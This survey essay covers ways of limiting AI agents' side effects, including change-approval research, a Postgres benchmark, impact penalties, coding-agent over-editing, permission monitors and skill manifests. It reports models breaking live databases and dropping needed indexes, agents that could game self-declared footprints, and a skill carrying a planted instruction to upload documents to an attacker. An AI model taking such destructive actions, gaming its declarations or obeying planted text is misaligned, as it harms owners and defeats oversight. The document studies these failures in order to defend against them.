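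The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of research with more than 31,000 professionals. It tested whether a more formal approval process was associated with a lower change fail rate and, in the passage that SQLServerCentral reproduces, reported "no evidence to support this hypothesis". It did find support for the idea that extra approvals make matters worse, because they slow releases and lead teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches. Similarly, the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Gene Kim, reported in a passage that Kosli quotes that external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had no correlation with the change fail rate.

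One likely reason is that board members far removed from a change might not understand its implications, as DORA's *Streamlining change approval* observes. It adds that reviewing every change in the same way leaves little time for the dangerous ones. It recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests and monitoring. It also reports that teams perform better when they clearly understand how to get a change approved, even if the process is traditional.

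These survey results show correlations. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. If so, a board could prevent some failures even though its organisation has as many as others do. Forrester's *The New Change Management* adds that DORA's research compares central with decentralised approval and doesn't test whether an organisation should have a change process at all. Forrester's own survey found a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability, but people whose systems rarely fail may call their change management effective for that reason. Forrester agrees with DORA about boards, having found no correlation between sending every change to one and better availability, better business results or fewer failed changes.

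The FCA's review covered more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, 98.4% of which caused no incident. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) summarises the findings, some of which support formal process. Firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. But firms that released changes more often had higher success rates, which fits DORA's argument about batches.

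The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) notes that some had never rejected one. Yet major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The boards may still help, because engineers who expect scrutiny may fix or drop a weak proposal before submitting it. The FCA suggested that the boards act more like flight control, coordinating changes rather than judging their safety. Emergency changes were less likely to fail than normal ones. The FCA wasn't sure why, but thought people might be more alert to risk during an incident.

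None of this research separately tests the part of change management most like a declared footprint, which is writing down the affected items and comparing them with the outcome. The research is more relevant to who should read an agent's declaration. A user who has never opened most of the files on an agent's list is much like a distant board, and will probably approve nearly everything. Automated checks for routine items and a reviewer who knows the system seem likely to work better.

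### AI models in the engineers' roles

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) applies change management to AI agents. PGAIBench is a benchmark that tests whether models can safely change a live database running Postgres, a widely used database program. AAA is a system that splits the work between two models and an ordinary program. PostgresAI sells database monitoring, cloning tools and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are dangerous alone and safe with clones.

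Most tests of coding agents apply a change in an isolated container and run some unit tests. PGAIBench gives the model a primary and a standby server (a replica that can take over if the primary fails), with other programs using the database at the same time, because a valid command can still cause an outage. For example, adding a rule to a table can require an exclusive lock. If a slow report is already reading the table, the command waits for the report to finish, and every new query on that table waits behind the command. Deleting a 128-row test copy of a table takes milliseconds, but deleting a 5.1-tebibyte table, as in one of the benchmark's scenarios, can stall the standby.

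Models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated the unstated frame condition that the database must not restart. Three attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped at a rehearsal, but only because the model's own check on the result failed. Grok 4.7 made the same mistake as the shop's engineer, dropping indexes that looked unused on the primary and crippling a replica that needed them.

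AAA (Analyst, Auditor, Actor) uses two models, neither of which can write to the production database. The Analyst investigates the problem and drafts a change request. The Actor, a program that follows fixed rules and involves no model, rehearses the steps on clones of the primary and its standby. If the rehearsal breaks queries, stalls on a lock or hangs the copying between servers, an automatic gate stops the change without consulting a model. The Auditor, a separate model, reads the request alongside the measurements from the clones and can approve it, reject it or send it back. Only the Actor can write to production, and it applies only approved steps.

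The Actor runs only the steps in the request, so the Analyst can't declare one command and execute another, as it could with a declared footprint. The approved commands can still have unforeseen effects, which the rehearsal is meant to find. A rehearsal requires the whole change to be written out beforehand, which is feasible for a database migration but not for most of a coding agent's work.

PostgresAI took the changes the models had made on their own and replayed them through the clone gate and the Auditor. Together these blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes (92.3%) and approved 377 of the 378 others (99.7%). Both figures matter, since a system that approved everything would have scored 100% on the other changes while blocking no harm. Of the 13 changes AAA stopped, 12 were harmful.

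The result is promising but weaker than it looks from the percentages. PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample. It was retrospective because the models had already made their changes without AAA, so nobody saw how an Analyst would respond to a rejection, or whether it would learn to write requests that get past the Auditor. It was in-sample because the test used the same cases that had informed the design, which tends to make any system look better than it is. There were also only 13 harms, and fewer distinct mistakes if three of the harms came from Fable's repeated attempts at one task. The 378 changes were "safe or unclassified", so 99.7% is not strictly the share of safe changes that AAA approved. Some of the unclassified ones may have done harm that the benchmark didn't measure.

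The choice of Auditor also matters, because models respond differently to the same evidence. For most models, measurements from the clones cleared up false alarms. But GLM-5.3 approved a command after it finished quickly on a small table, although the same command would have held a dangerous lock on a large table. Claude Haiku 5.5 mistook ordinary noise in the measurements for signs of trouble and blocked almost everything.

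## The case for penalising impact instead of asking about it

Declarations and change requests both need somebody to write down in advance what will change. Penalising impact during training, which researchers call impact regularisation, needs no statement from the agent. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. With a penalty for impact, the program should learn to do its job and leave everything else alone.

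The argument for penalising impact is that nobody can list every harm in advance. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room can add a penalty for breaking the vase in its way, but the room will also contain things the designer never thought of. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. The task part is fairly easy to write, but the environment part is hard because of the frame problem, which here means having to specify everything the robot should leave unchanged. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for the environment part.

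A penalty during training changes what the agent tends to do, whether or not anyone is watching when it acts, while a declaration helps only if someone or something checks it.

### How the penalty works

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step *t*, the agent receives

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

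Here *r* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, where a state is a full description of the environment at one moment. The baseline *s*′ is the state the designer compares against to measure the agent's effects, *d* is the deviation from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible, so an agent banned from making irreversible changes couldn't make one. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

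The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

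The sum runs over every state *s* in the set *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from *x* to *y* and 0 if it can't. Another version discounts states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a board has two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, and it will break a vase if it enters the top middle square. It earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per move. The shortcut through the vase takes two moves and earns 48, and the detour along the bottom row takes four and earns 46.

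The robot can stand in five squares while the vase is whole and in all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. At the start the robot can reach all 11, since it could break the vase later. After breaking the vase, it can reach only six, so it has lost 5 of the 11 and the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it takes the detour, it loses none. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, when the vase breaks, the robot earns about 43.5 by the shortcut and still earns 46 by the detour. If β were below 4.4, the robot would break the vase anyway.

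### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for some goal other than the task. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect by taking action *a* now and pursuing that goal from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

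PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

SCALE(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

where λ does the same job as β. Dividing by SCALE stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

On the same board, one auxiliary goal gives a point for every move that ends with the vase whole, and another gives a point for every move that ends with the robot in the bottom left corner. Points on each move are worth 0.9 times as much as points on the move before, so a point on every move forever is worth 10. At the start, SCALE is 10 for the vase goal plus 9 for the corner goal, or 19.

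| First move | Vase goal | Corner goal | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, breaking the vase | 0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 0.57 |
| Down | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |

Suppose the task now gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with the same discount, and the run continues afterwards. Without a penalty, the shortcut is worth 0.90 and the detour 0.73. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the shortcut's value falls to 0.46 and the detour's to 0.62, so the robot takes the detour.

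AUP penalises the move down, even though it brings the robot closer to the corner, because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. This is deliberate, because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that is about to shut down, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it for doing so.

One of the goals in this example concerns the vase, but Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects on their test boards. They took this as support for the idea that an action that makes many arbitrary goals harder to achieve will usually do the same to the goal the designer had in mind.

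### What to measure the change against

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute because it needs no simulation, but it also penalises the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. A coding agent with this baseline would have a reason to revert work that a colleague added while the agent was running.

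The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalised for it. This baseline goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), in which Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with one where nobody had ever switched the system on. According to Lindner and colleagues, the paper discusses the problem in the abstract and doesn't settle on a formula. Armstrong and Levinstein did stress that the comparison should use coarse, meaningful features of the world, so that irrelevant details don't dominate it.

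Inaction is a poor baseline when the task is to prevent something. In another test world from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. To avoid further penalties, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which they call offsetting. An agent that repaired a failing nightly backup could likewise gain by disabling it again after receiving its reward.

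Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped it. The agent is penalised for each effect once, when it acts, so undoing useful work later doesn't reduce the penalty. On its own, this comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. The remedy is to simulate the future both with and without the action, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either case, and compare the results.

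Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 the best possible, and found that an agent with the wrong baseline for its penalty did worse than one with no penalty. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while one with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0. With the vase on the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with the discounted version of relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0. The researchers had tried eight values of β for every combination and kept the best, so these failures weren't due to poor tuning.

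The penalty did help where the task gave the agent an incentive to do damage. In a third environment, taking the shortest path to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner, where it could not be retrieved. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty, under all three baselines.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five boards. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

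| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

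The full version of AUP passed every test, but it had a perfect model of each board to plan with. A version that had to learn without a model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. Boards this small can isolate a bad incentive clearly, but they can't show whether anyone could compute the penalty for a larger world. Krakovna and colleagues said that exact relative reachability, which compares every pair of states, was not practical for anything larger than these boards.

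### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried to build a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid, adding or removing cells. It earns points for removing red patterns or filling blue squares, and then heads for an exit. Fragile green patterns lie along the way, but they do not affect the reward. Because each cell affects its neighbours, one careless action can set off a long chain of changes.

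Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by running the grid for 1,000 more steps after the agent had finished, doing the same with a grid the agent had never touched, and measuring how far the average patterns differed. They did not train the agent on this score, because it would then learn only to avoid the particular damage the score measures. In training they used a much cruder penalty of λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state.

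Agents with no penalty learned their tasks within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early on, as they stopped moving around aimlessly, and then levelled off well above zero. On grids where nothing moved by itself, λ = 1 gave the best trade-off, though Wainwright and Eckersley still rated its safety as quite poor. At higher values, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished.

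Some levels contained spawners, cells that create new life at random. The penalty made agents more disruptive in these levels, because they destroyed spawners to keep the grid as they had found it, a known fault of using the starting state as the baseline. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a mild penalty left it almost unable to do so, without making it any safer.

These results count against the starting-state baseline more than against impact penalties in general. Wainwright and Eckersley chose that baseline partly because it needed no simulator. They thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended AUP to more complex environments in 2020.

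### Objections and replies

By 2021 the field had enough proposals for Lindner and colleagues to review the problems with them. They called the approach promising but found a difficulty in every part of the formula.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a car's driving system does nothing on a motorway, the car crashes, so a baseline of inaction treats a crash as normal. An expert could write a safe default policy to use as the baseline instead, but that takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control. Many of a coding agent's jobs avoid this problem, because a half-finished refactoring is usually harmless if left alone, though a half-finished database migration may not be.

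Designers also sometimes want offsetting. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door and gives no credit when it closes it. In 2020, Krakovna and co-workers suggested returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues replied that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose the continuing reward, and that many tasks have no clear finished state. They proposed using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps it took to complete the task, which it should undo. They didn't know how to do this for tasks without a goal state.

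Another difficulty is that in a chaotic world every action changes almost everything. Even walking across a room eventually alters the weather. A penalty that counts all these changes will stop the agent from acting at all, and a weaker one may let real damage through. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting consequences. Measuring only coarse features of the world helps somewhat. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two exact histories, so that random disturbances average out. According to the review, nobody was yet known to have turned this into a working method.

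The most serious objection for software is that the size of a change doesn't measure its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system would choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Similarly, a build that writes ten thousand cache files makes a larger change than an edit that switches off password checks. AUP partly addresses this, because designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about. But then they have to specify what they care about, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

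Finally, somebody has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggested starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that the useful range can be very narrow, so one reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing damage. They also suggested that a large penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. That version would keep the impact measure but bring back a person to judge the result, much as a footprint check does.

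### Impact penalties and language models

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies an impact measure to language-model agents, and none of it trains an agent with relative reachability or AUP on real computer work. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), one reason is that these measures require the designer to observe the state of the environment, and nobody can completely observe the settings where advanced agents work. Kovalenko and Redchych note in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) that researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' side effects during evaluation rather than training.

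Their own experiment provides evidence on whether punishing bad actions works, though it didn't use an impact penalty. They trained small models to use simulated tools such as a calendar and a mailbox, then trained them further to avoid particular mistakes, including needless tool calls and deletions without the user's consent. This did no better than further training on good examples alone.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest relative of AUP, a method applied when the agent chooses an action, not in training. Several weaker models score each option, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that option and their scores for a cautious default. The method deals with the problem of choosing λ by adjusting it after each step. λ goes up if the agent did something wrong and down if it didn't, until the rate of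 violations settles near a target chosen by the user.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, the unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent scored about as well as before. A 5% target lowered the rate to 6.2% but cut the average score from 54 to 39.5. In a test on a coding agent, the method also kept violations near the target, though the agent solved fewer tasks. The method measures reviewers' opinions, not changes to the world, and someone has to notice a violation for λ to adjust to it. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, which include the loss of a production database.

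Researchers have had more success with a narrower version of the problem, in which a model asked to fix a bug rewrites far more code than it needs to. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave incorrect fixes a reward of 0 and correct fixes a reward of 1 minus a penalty for the share of lines changed. In effect, the penalty uses a starting-state baseline, which works here because nobody else is editing the code. It applied only when enough of the model's attempts at a given problem succeeded, so that the model didn't learn to do nothing.

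They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on Python bugs. Rewarding correctness alone raised the share of correct fixes from 86% to 90%, but the share that were both correct and no longer than the reference fix fell from 61% to 47%. With the penalty, those shares were 91% and 82%. So training for correctness alone had made the model's edits longer, and the penalty more than reversed this without reducing correctness.

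*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah et al., 2026) found that a similar reward roughly halved the size of a small model's edits to single Rust functions and usually improved its success rate. But the model returned about 20% of the functions unchanged and sometimes skipped required edits. For example, when a task involved updating a renamed error type throughout a function, the model left the old type in place. SafeLife's agents had shown the same fault in a more extreme form.

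A simple instruction may partly limit a model's impact. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) reports that telling models to preserve the original code cut their excess editing by about a third and slightly raised the number of correct fixes. A strict prompt had no consistent effect in the CROCODIL tests, perhaps because the model tested there was much weaker.

Even for code, the size of a change is a poor guide to what an agent should have left alone. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On one benchmark, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation, which a reviewer might welcome. To find unnecessary code, they removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They then checked how well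 this method identified code in places the developer had never touched. It scored 0.718 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.478 for block size.

### Size and surprise

An impact penalty depends on the size of a change, whereas a footprint check depends on whether the agent declared it. Four examples show where they differ.

| Change | Example | Impact penalty | Footprint check |
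|---|---|---|---|
| Large, declared | The agent says it will delete 140 files and deletes them | Discourages it | Finds no divergence |
| Large, undeclared | The agent declares one file named `~` and deletes the home directory | Discourages it | Flags it |
| Small, declared | The agent says it will edit one line of a settings file and does so | Barely responds | Finds no divergence |
| Small, undeclared | While upgrading a library, the agent reads an access token it never mentioned | Barely responds | Flags it |

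Training with an impact penalty makes an agent less inclined to make large changes, even ones it declares. This helps if the user wanted the 140 files sorted into folders, because the agent is less likely to delete them. If the user did want them deleted, the penalty gives the agent a reason to leave the job half done. Comparing the declared footprint with the actual one doesn't help in either case, because the two match, but a person who reads the declaration beforehand can tell which case it is.

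The home directory is the easy case in principle, since both the penalty and the footprint check respond to it, though at different times. A penalty can only make the mistake less likely, and an agent that misunderstands what its command will do may still run it. A footprint check would still detect the mismatch between the declared and actual effects, though perhaps too late to prevent the loss.

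Reading a token changes no files, so a measure that counts changes scores it zero. AUP could in theory penalise the read, because an agent with a new token can do more than it could before, but the designer would need a model of what the token allows. Crane's company didn't know that its own token could delete a volume. A footprint check works without that knowledge, because it only has to record that the agent opened a file it hadn't listed. In the PocketOS case, that would have happened before the deletion.

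Neither check responds to a small, declared change, even one that turns off the nightly backup by editing a single line in the settings file.

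## The case for fixing the agent's limits from outside

An owner who wants to protect the nightly backup can deny the agent write access to the settings file. Any edit to the file then fails, even if it is small or the agent declared it. On this view, an agent's declaration is at most a request for access and should never set the agent's limits. The owner grants the least access the task needs, and a monitor outside the agent enforces the grant.

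The principles are much older than language models. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes three of them from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Least privilege means a program gets only the access its job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, including repeated ones. Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses anything nobody has explicitly allowed. The PocketOS token, which could do far more than manage web domains, violated least privilege.

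A good reason not to let the agent set its own limits is that it works out what access it needs from its instructions, its memory and whatever it has just read, and an attacker may have planted text in any of these. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* argues that a system that simply followed the agent's stated needs would let the attacker decide what access to grant. Agents can also game self-reports. Under ActionClaim, for example, an agent that declares the maximum impact always passes. A good record doesn't justify letting the agent choose either, because skill at programming is no evidence that it can resist a planted instruction.

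### What the monitor has to guarantee

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* states the guarantee in terms of protected effects, the ones an owner wants to control, such as writing to a folder or contacting a server. Req(*a*) is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as requested by an action *a*. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set that the action really produces when it runs in state *S*. The state includes the model, the harness, the agent's memory and tools, and the stage the task has reached. The condition is

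Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An action may do less than the monitor checked, but not more.

The monitor allows an action only if Req(*a*) lies within *P*, the permissions now active, which in turn lie within *B*, the most the owner has granted. That gives a chain:

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

No series of actions can produce an effect outside the grant if the chain holds for every action and three other conditions are met: no protected effect can bypass the monitor, the agent can't alter the monitor, and a sub-agent never gets more access than the agent that started it. A program can check the chain's second and third links by comparing lists, but the first link depends on how the tools really behave, so it is the hardest to guarantee.

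Suppose the owner lets a coding agent read a repository, edit its source code and run its tests, but not use the network. During the session, the harness reloads its settings and adds a service with network access, but doesn't notify the monitor. The agent runs the tests again, and the test runner sends its output to the new service's server. Req(*a*) is still {run tests}, but Eff(*S*, *a*) has become {run tests, send data}. The monitor approves the call because it applies the right rule to outdated information about the tools, and every further test run sends out more data.

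Even an honest agent would have declared only a test run, so asking it wouldn't have helped. The monitor needs to intercept the network connection itself, for example by checking each request a running program makes to the operating system.

Even if the condition holds, it covers effects one at a time, so an agent that is allowed to read a secret and to send messages can leak the secret through two permitted actions.

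### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

The permissions an agent needs change during a task. When it moves from testing code to pushing it to a shared server, it needs a new permission, although nothing about the agent has changed. A single fixed grant either includes that permission from the start or blocks the push. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes letting the active permissions rise and fall beneath a fixed ceiling.

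Suppose the ceiling *B* is {read code, edit code, run tests, push code}, and the agent starts with {read code, run tests}. It then proposes {read code, edit code, run tests, deploy}. The monitor applies

new *P* = proposal ∩ *B*

where ∩ keeps only the items that appear in both sets. "Deploy" drops out because the ceiling doesn't include it. "Edit code" is under the ceiling, but it is an increase, so the agent must also meet a condition that the owner set in the grant, such as a record of passing tests. The agent can give up permissions without meeting any condition. Only a new grant from the owner can raise the ceiling.

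The ceiling holds even if the evidence for granting permissions is easy to fake. An agent can produce test results, a work history or a declaration of effects by itself, so a hijacked agent might earn every permission under the ceiling, but none above it. Making the agent earn its permissions still reduces accidental damage, because it holds fewer of them most of the time. For a firm limit below the ceiling, the most dangerous permissions must depend on something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature. Unused permissions should also lapse, or the agent will gradually collect every permission under the ceiling and keep them all.

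The grant also lists the changes to the agent or its surroundings that do not invalidate the grant. If someone switches the agent to another company's model, the monitor may suspend the grant even though the permissions are the same, because the owner approved a different agent.

This argument is entirely mathematical, and no measurements support it. Nobody has shown how often grants would go out of date or how often owners would have to renew them, and the paper gives no general method for choosing the ceiling.

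### Who writes the declaration

An agent can declare what a single action will affect, a tool's author can declare once what the tool does for every future use, and the owner can declare a policy on what agents may do at all. In the logging upgrade, the agent would list three files and a package server. The author of a general-purpose upgrade tool might list file access, the shell and the network, without knowing anything about this project. The owner might rule out reading credentials, whatever the task.

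A declaration can come from the agent, which has the details of the current task; the tool author, who knows the code; or the owner, who knows which losses would hurt most. On this view, only the owner's declaration should set limits, but the monitor may need the tool author's declaration to work out Req(*a*). If the tool author's declaration omits an effect, the monitor can approve an action without checking for that effect.

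The largest body of evidence on how accurate authors' declarations are comes from agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a job such as editing Word files. Users download skills from marketplaces such as ClawHub and skillsmp, and the agent then follows them with all the access it already has.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the capabilities in a skill's documentation with those in its code. Each capability is a type of resource paired with a level of access, such as reading files. The comparison has four possible outcomes, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted close equivalents of all four among 770 skills that declared any tools.

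| Outcome | Relation | Example | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | *D* and *C* are the same | Declares reading files, and reads files | 166 (22%) |
| Over-declaration | *D* has everything in *C* and more | Declares reading and writing, but only reads | 147 (19%) |
| Under-declaration | *C* has everything in *D* and more | Declares reading, but also runs shell commands | 300 (39%) |
| Mixed | Each has something the other lacks | Declares reading and writing, but reads and uses the network | 157 (20%) |

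These outcomes resemble the undeclared effects and unused declarations that a footprint check finds, but they concern what the code could do in any run. A skill that can write files hasn't over-declared just because one task didn't require it to write any.

Pandey and colleagues started with 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. Of those 770, 457 (59%) had files that could do something their authors hadn't declared, counting both under-declared and mixed cases. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access. The comparison couldn't cover credentials, because the format has no way to declare them. On ClawHub, 88% of the skills that declared tools understated their capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

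These figures depend on a language model's reading of each skill's files. Metano Labs, which employs most of the researchers, built the scanner, and no outsider has checked its labels. Test runs support the same conclusion, however. Of 91 skills that declared capabilities and used a comparable one in a sandbox, 54 used a kind they hadn't declared. Some of that activity may have come from the agent running the test, since most skills ran once with no comparison run.

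*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when human reviewers examined 633 skills, including ClawHub's 500 most downloaded. Of those 500, 259 were inconsistent with their own descriptions. Across all 633, the reviewers found 442 inconsistencies. In 218 the skill lacked something it promised, in 183 it contradicted its description, and in only 41 it did something the description never mentioned. Part of the difference probably comes from what the two studies counted as a declaration. Pandey and colleagues used the list of tools in the header, while Meng and colleagues used statements anywhere in the skill. A skill's author may explain in the text that a script uploads a file but leave network access off the header's list.

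Guo and colleagues audited ClawHub's 2,500 most downloaded skills, and only 9.9% passed without any finding. They didn't report how many skills fell under each of the four outcomes, and their verdicts also cover malicious code and dangerous combinations of skills. The verdicts vary with the auditing model. On the same 20 skills, one model flagged 5% for manual review and another flagged 45%.

### Making a manifest binding

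Phone apps and browser extensions, by contrast, tend to request more access than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks any access an app hasn't requested, so developers request plenty, but a skill's tool list doesn't block anything. In at least one major harness, the list only turns off confirmation prompts for the tools it names, and the agent can still call every other tool. A skill that lists only file reading can therefore still run shell commands, subject to the usual prompts. The list changes what can happen without a prompt only when it names more tools than the skill needs, as it did in 304 of the 770 skills.

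Pan and colleagues built SkillGuard to turn this list into a real limit. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists capabilities and whether to allow, deny or ask the user about each one. An entry can also restrict a capability, for example to a single folder. Before each tool call, the harness runs SkillGuard, which translates the call into a capability and looks it up in the session's permissions. For a shell command, a small read-only agent examines it and any scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need.

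In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contains a planted instruction to run a "backup" script that sends the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocks the script because its analysis finds that the script needs to post data to the web, which isn't in the manifest.

The researchers tested 50 skills containing planted attacks on each of three harnesses running small models. SkillGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% when the planted instruction blended in, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when it was obvious. Codex gained the most on the blended-in attacks, which succeeded 3 times instead of 12, but it also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 32 of 41 instead of 40. The other two harnesses completed as many as before.

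More than half the attacks that worked without SkillGuard still worked in the blended case. One likely reason is that the test automatically approved every permission in the manifest, so an attack that needed only those permissions could go ahead. The manifests were also better than a marketplace would supply, because two of the researchers wrote them after studying the clean version of each skill. For shell commands, SkillGuard relies on a language model's forecast of what a script will do. A sandbox that cut off the network would stop an upload even if the forecast was wrong.

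### Effects in the programming language

A developer can also build the limits into the program that runs the agent. In many programming languages, a function's type specifies what kind of data it takes and returns, and the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that doesn't match. An effect type also specifies which outside operations the function may request. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a code review to introduce a language of the same name, designed for agents on this principle.

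In the ETAS example, an agent reads a repository and proposes a patch, a person approves it, and the program applies it. The agent's type includes `![Repo.read]`, so it may ask to read the repository but not to change it. The function that applies the patch must obey the rule `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`, so it must ask for approval before it asks to write. The compiler checks this order in advance where it can. Where the order depends on events during the run, ETAS adds a monitor that refuses any request that would break the rule.

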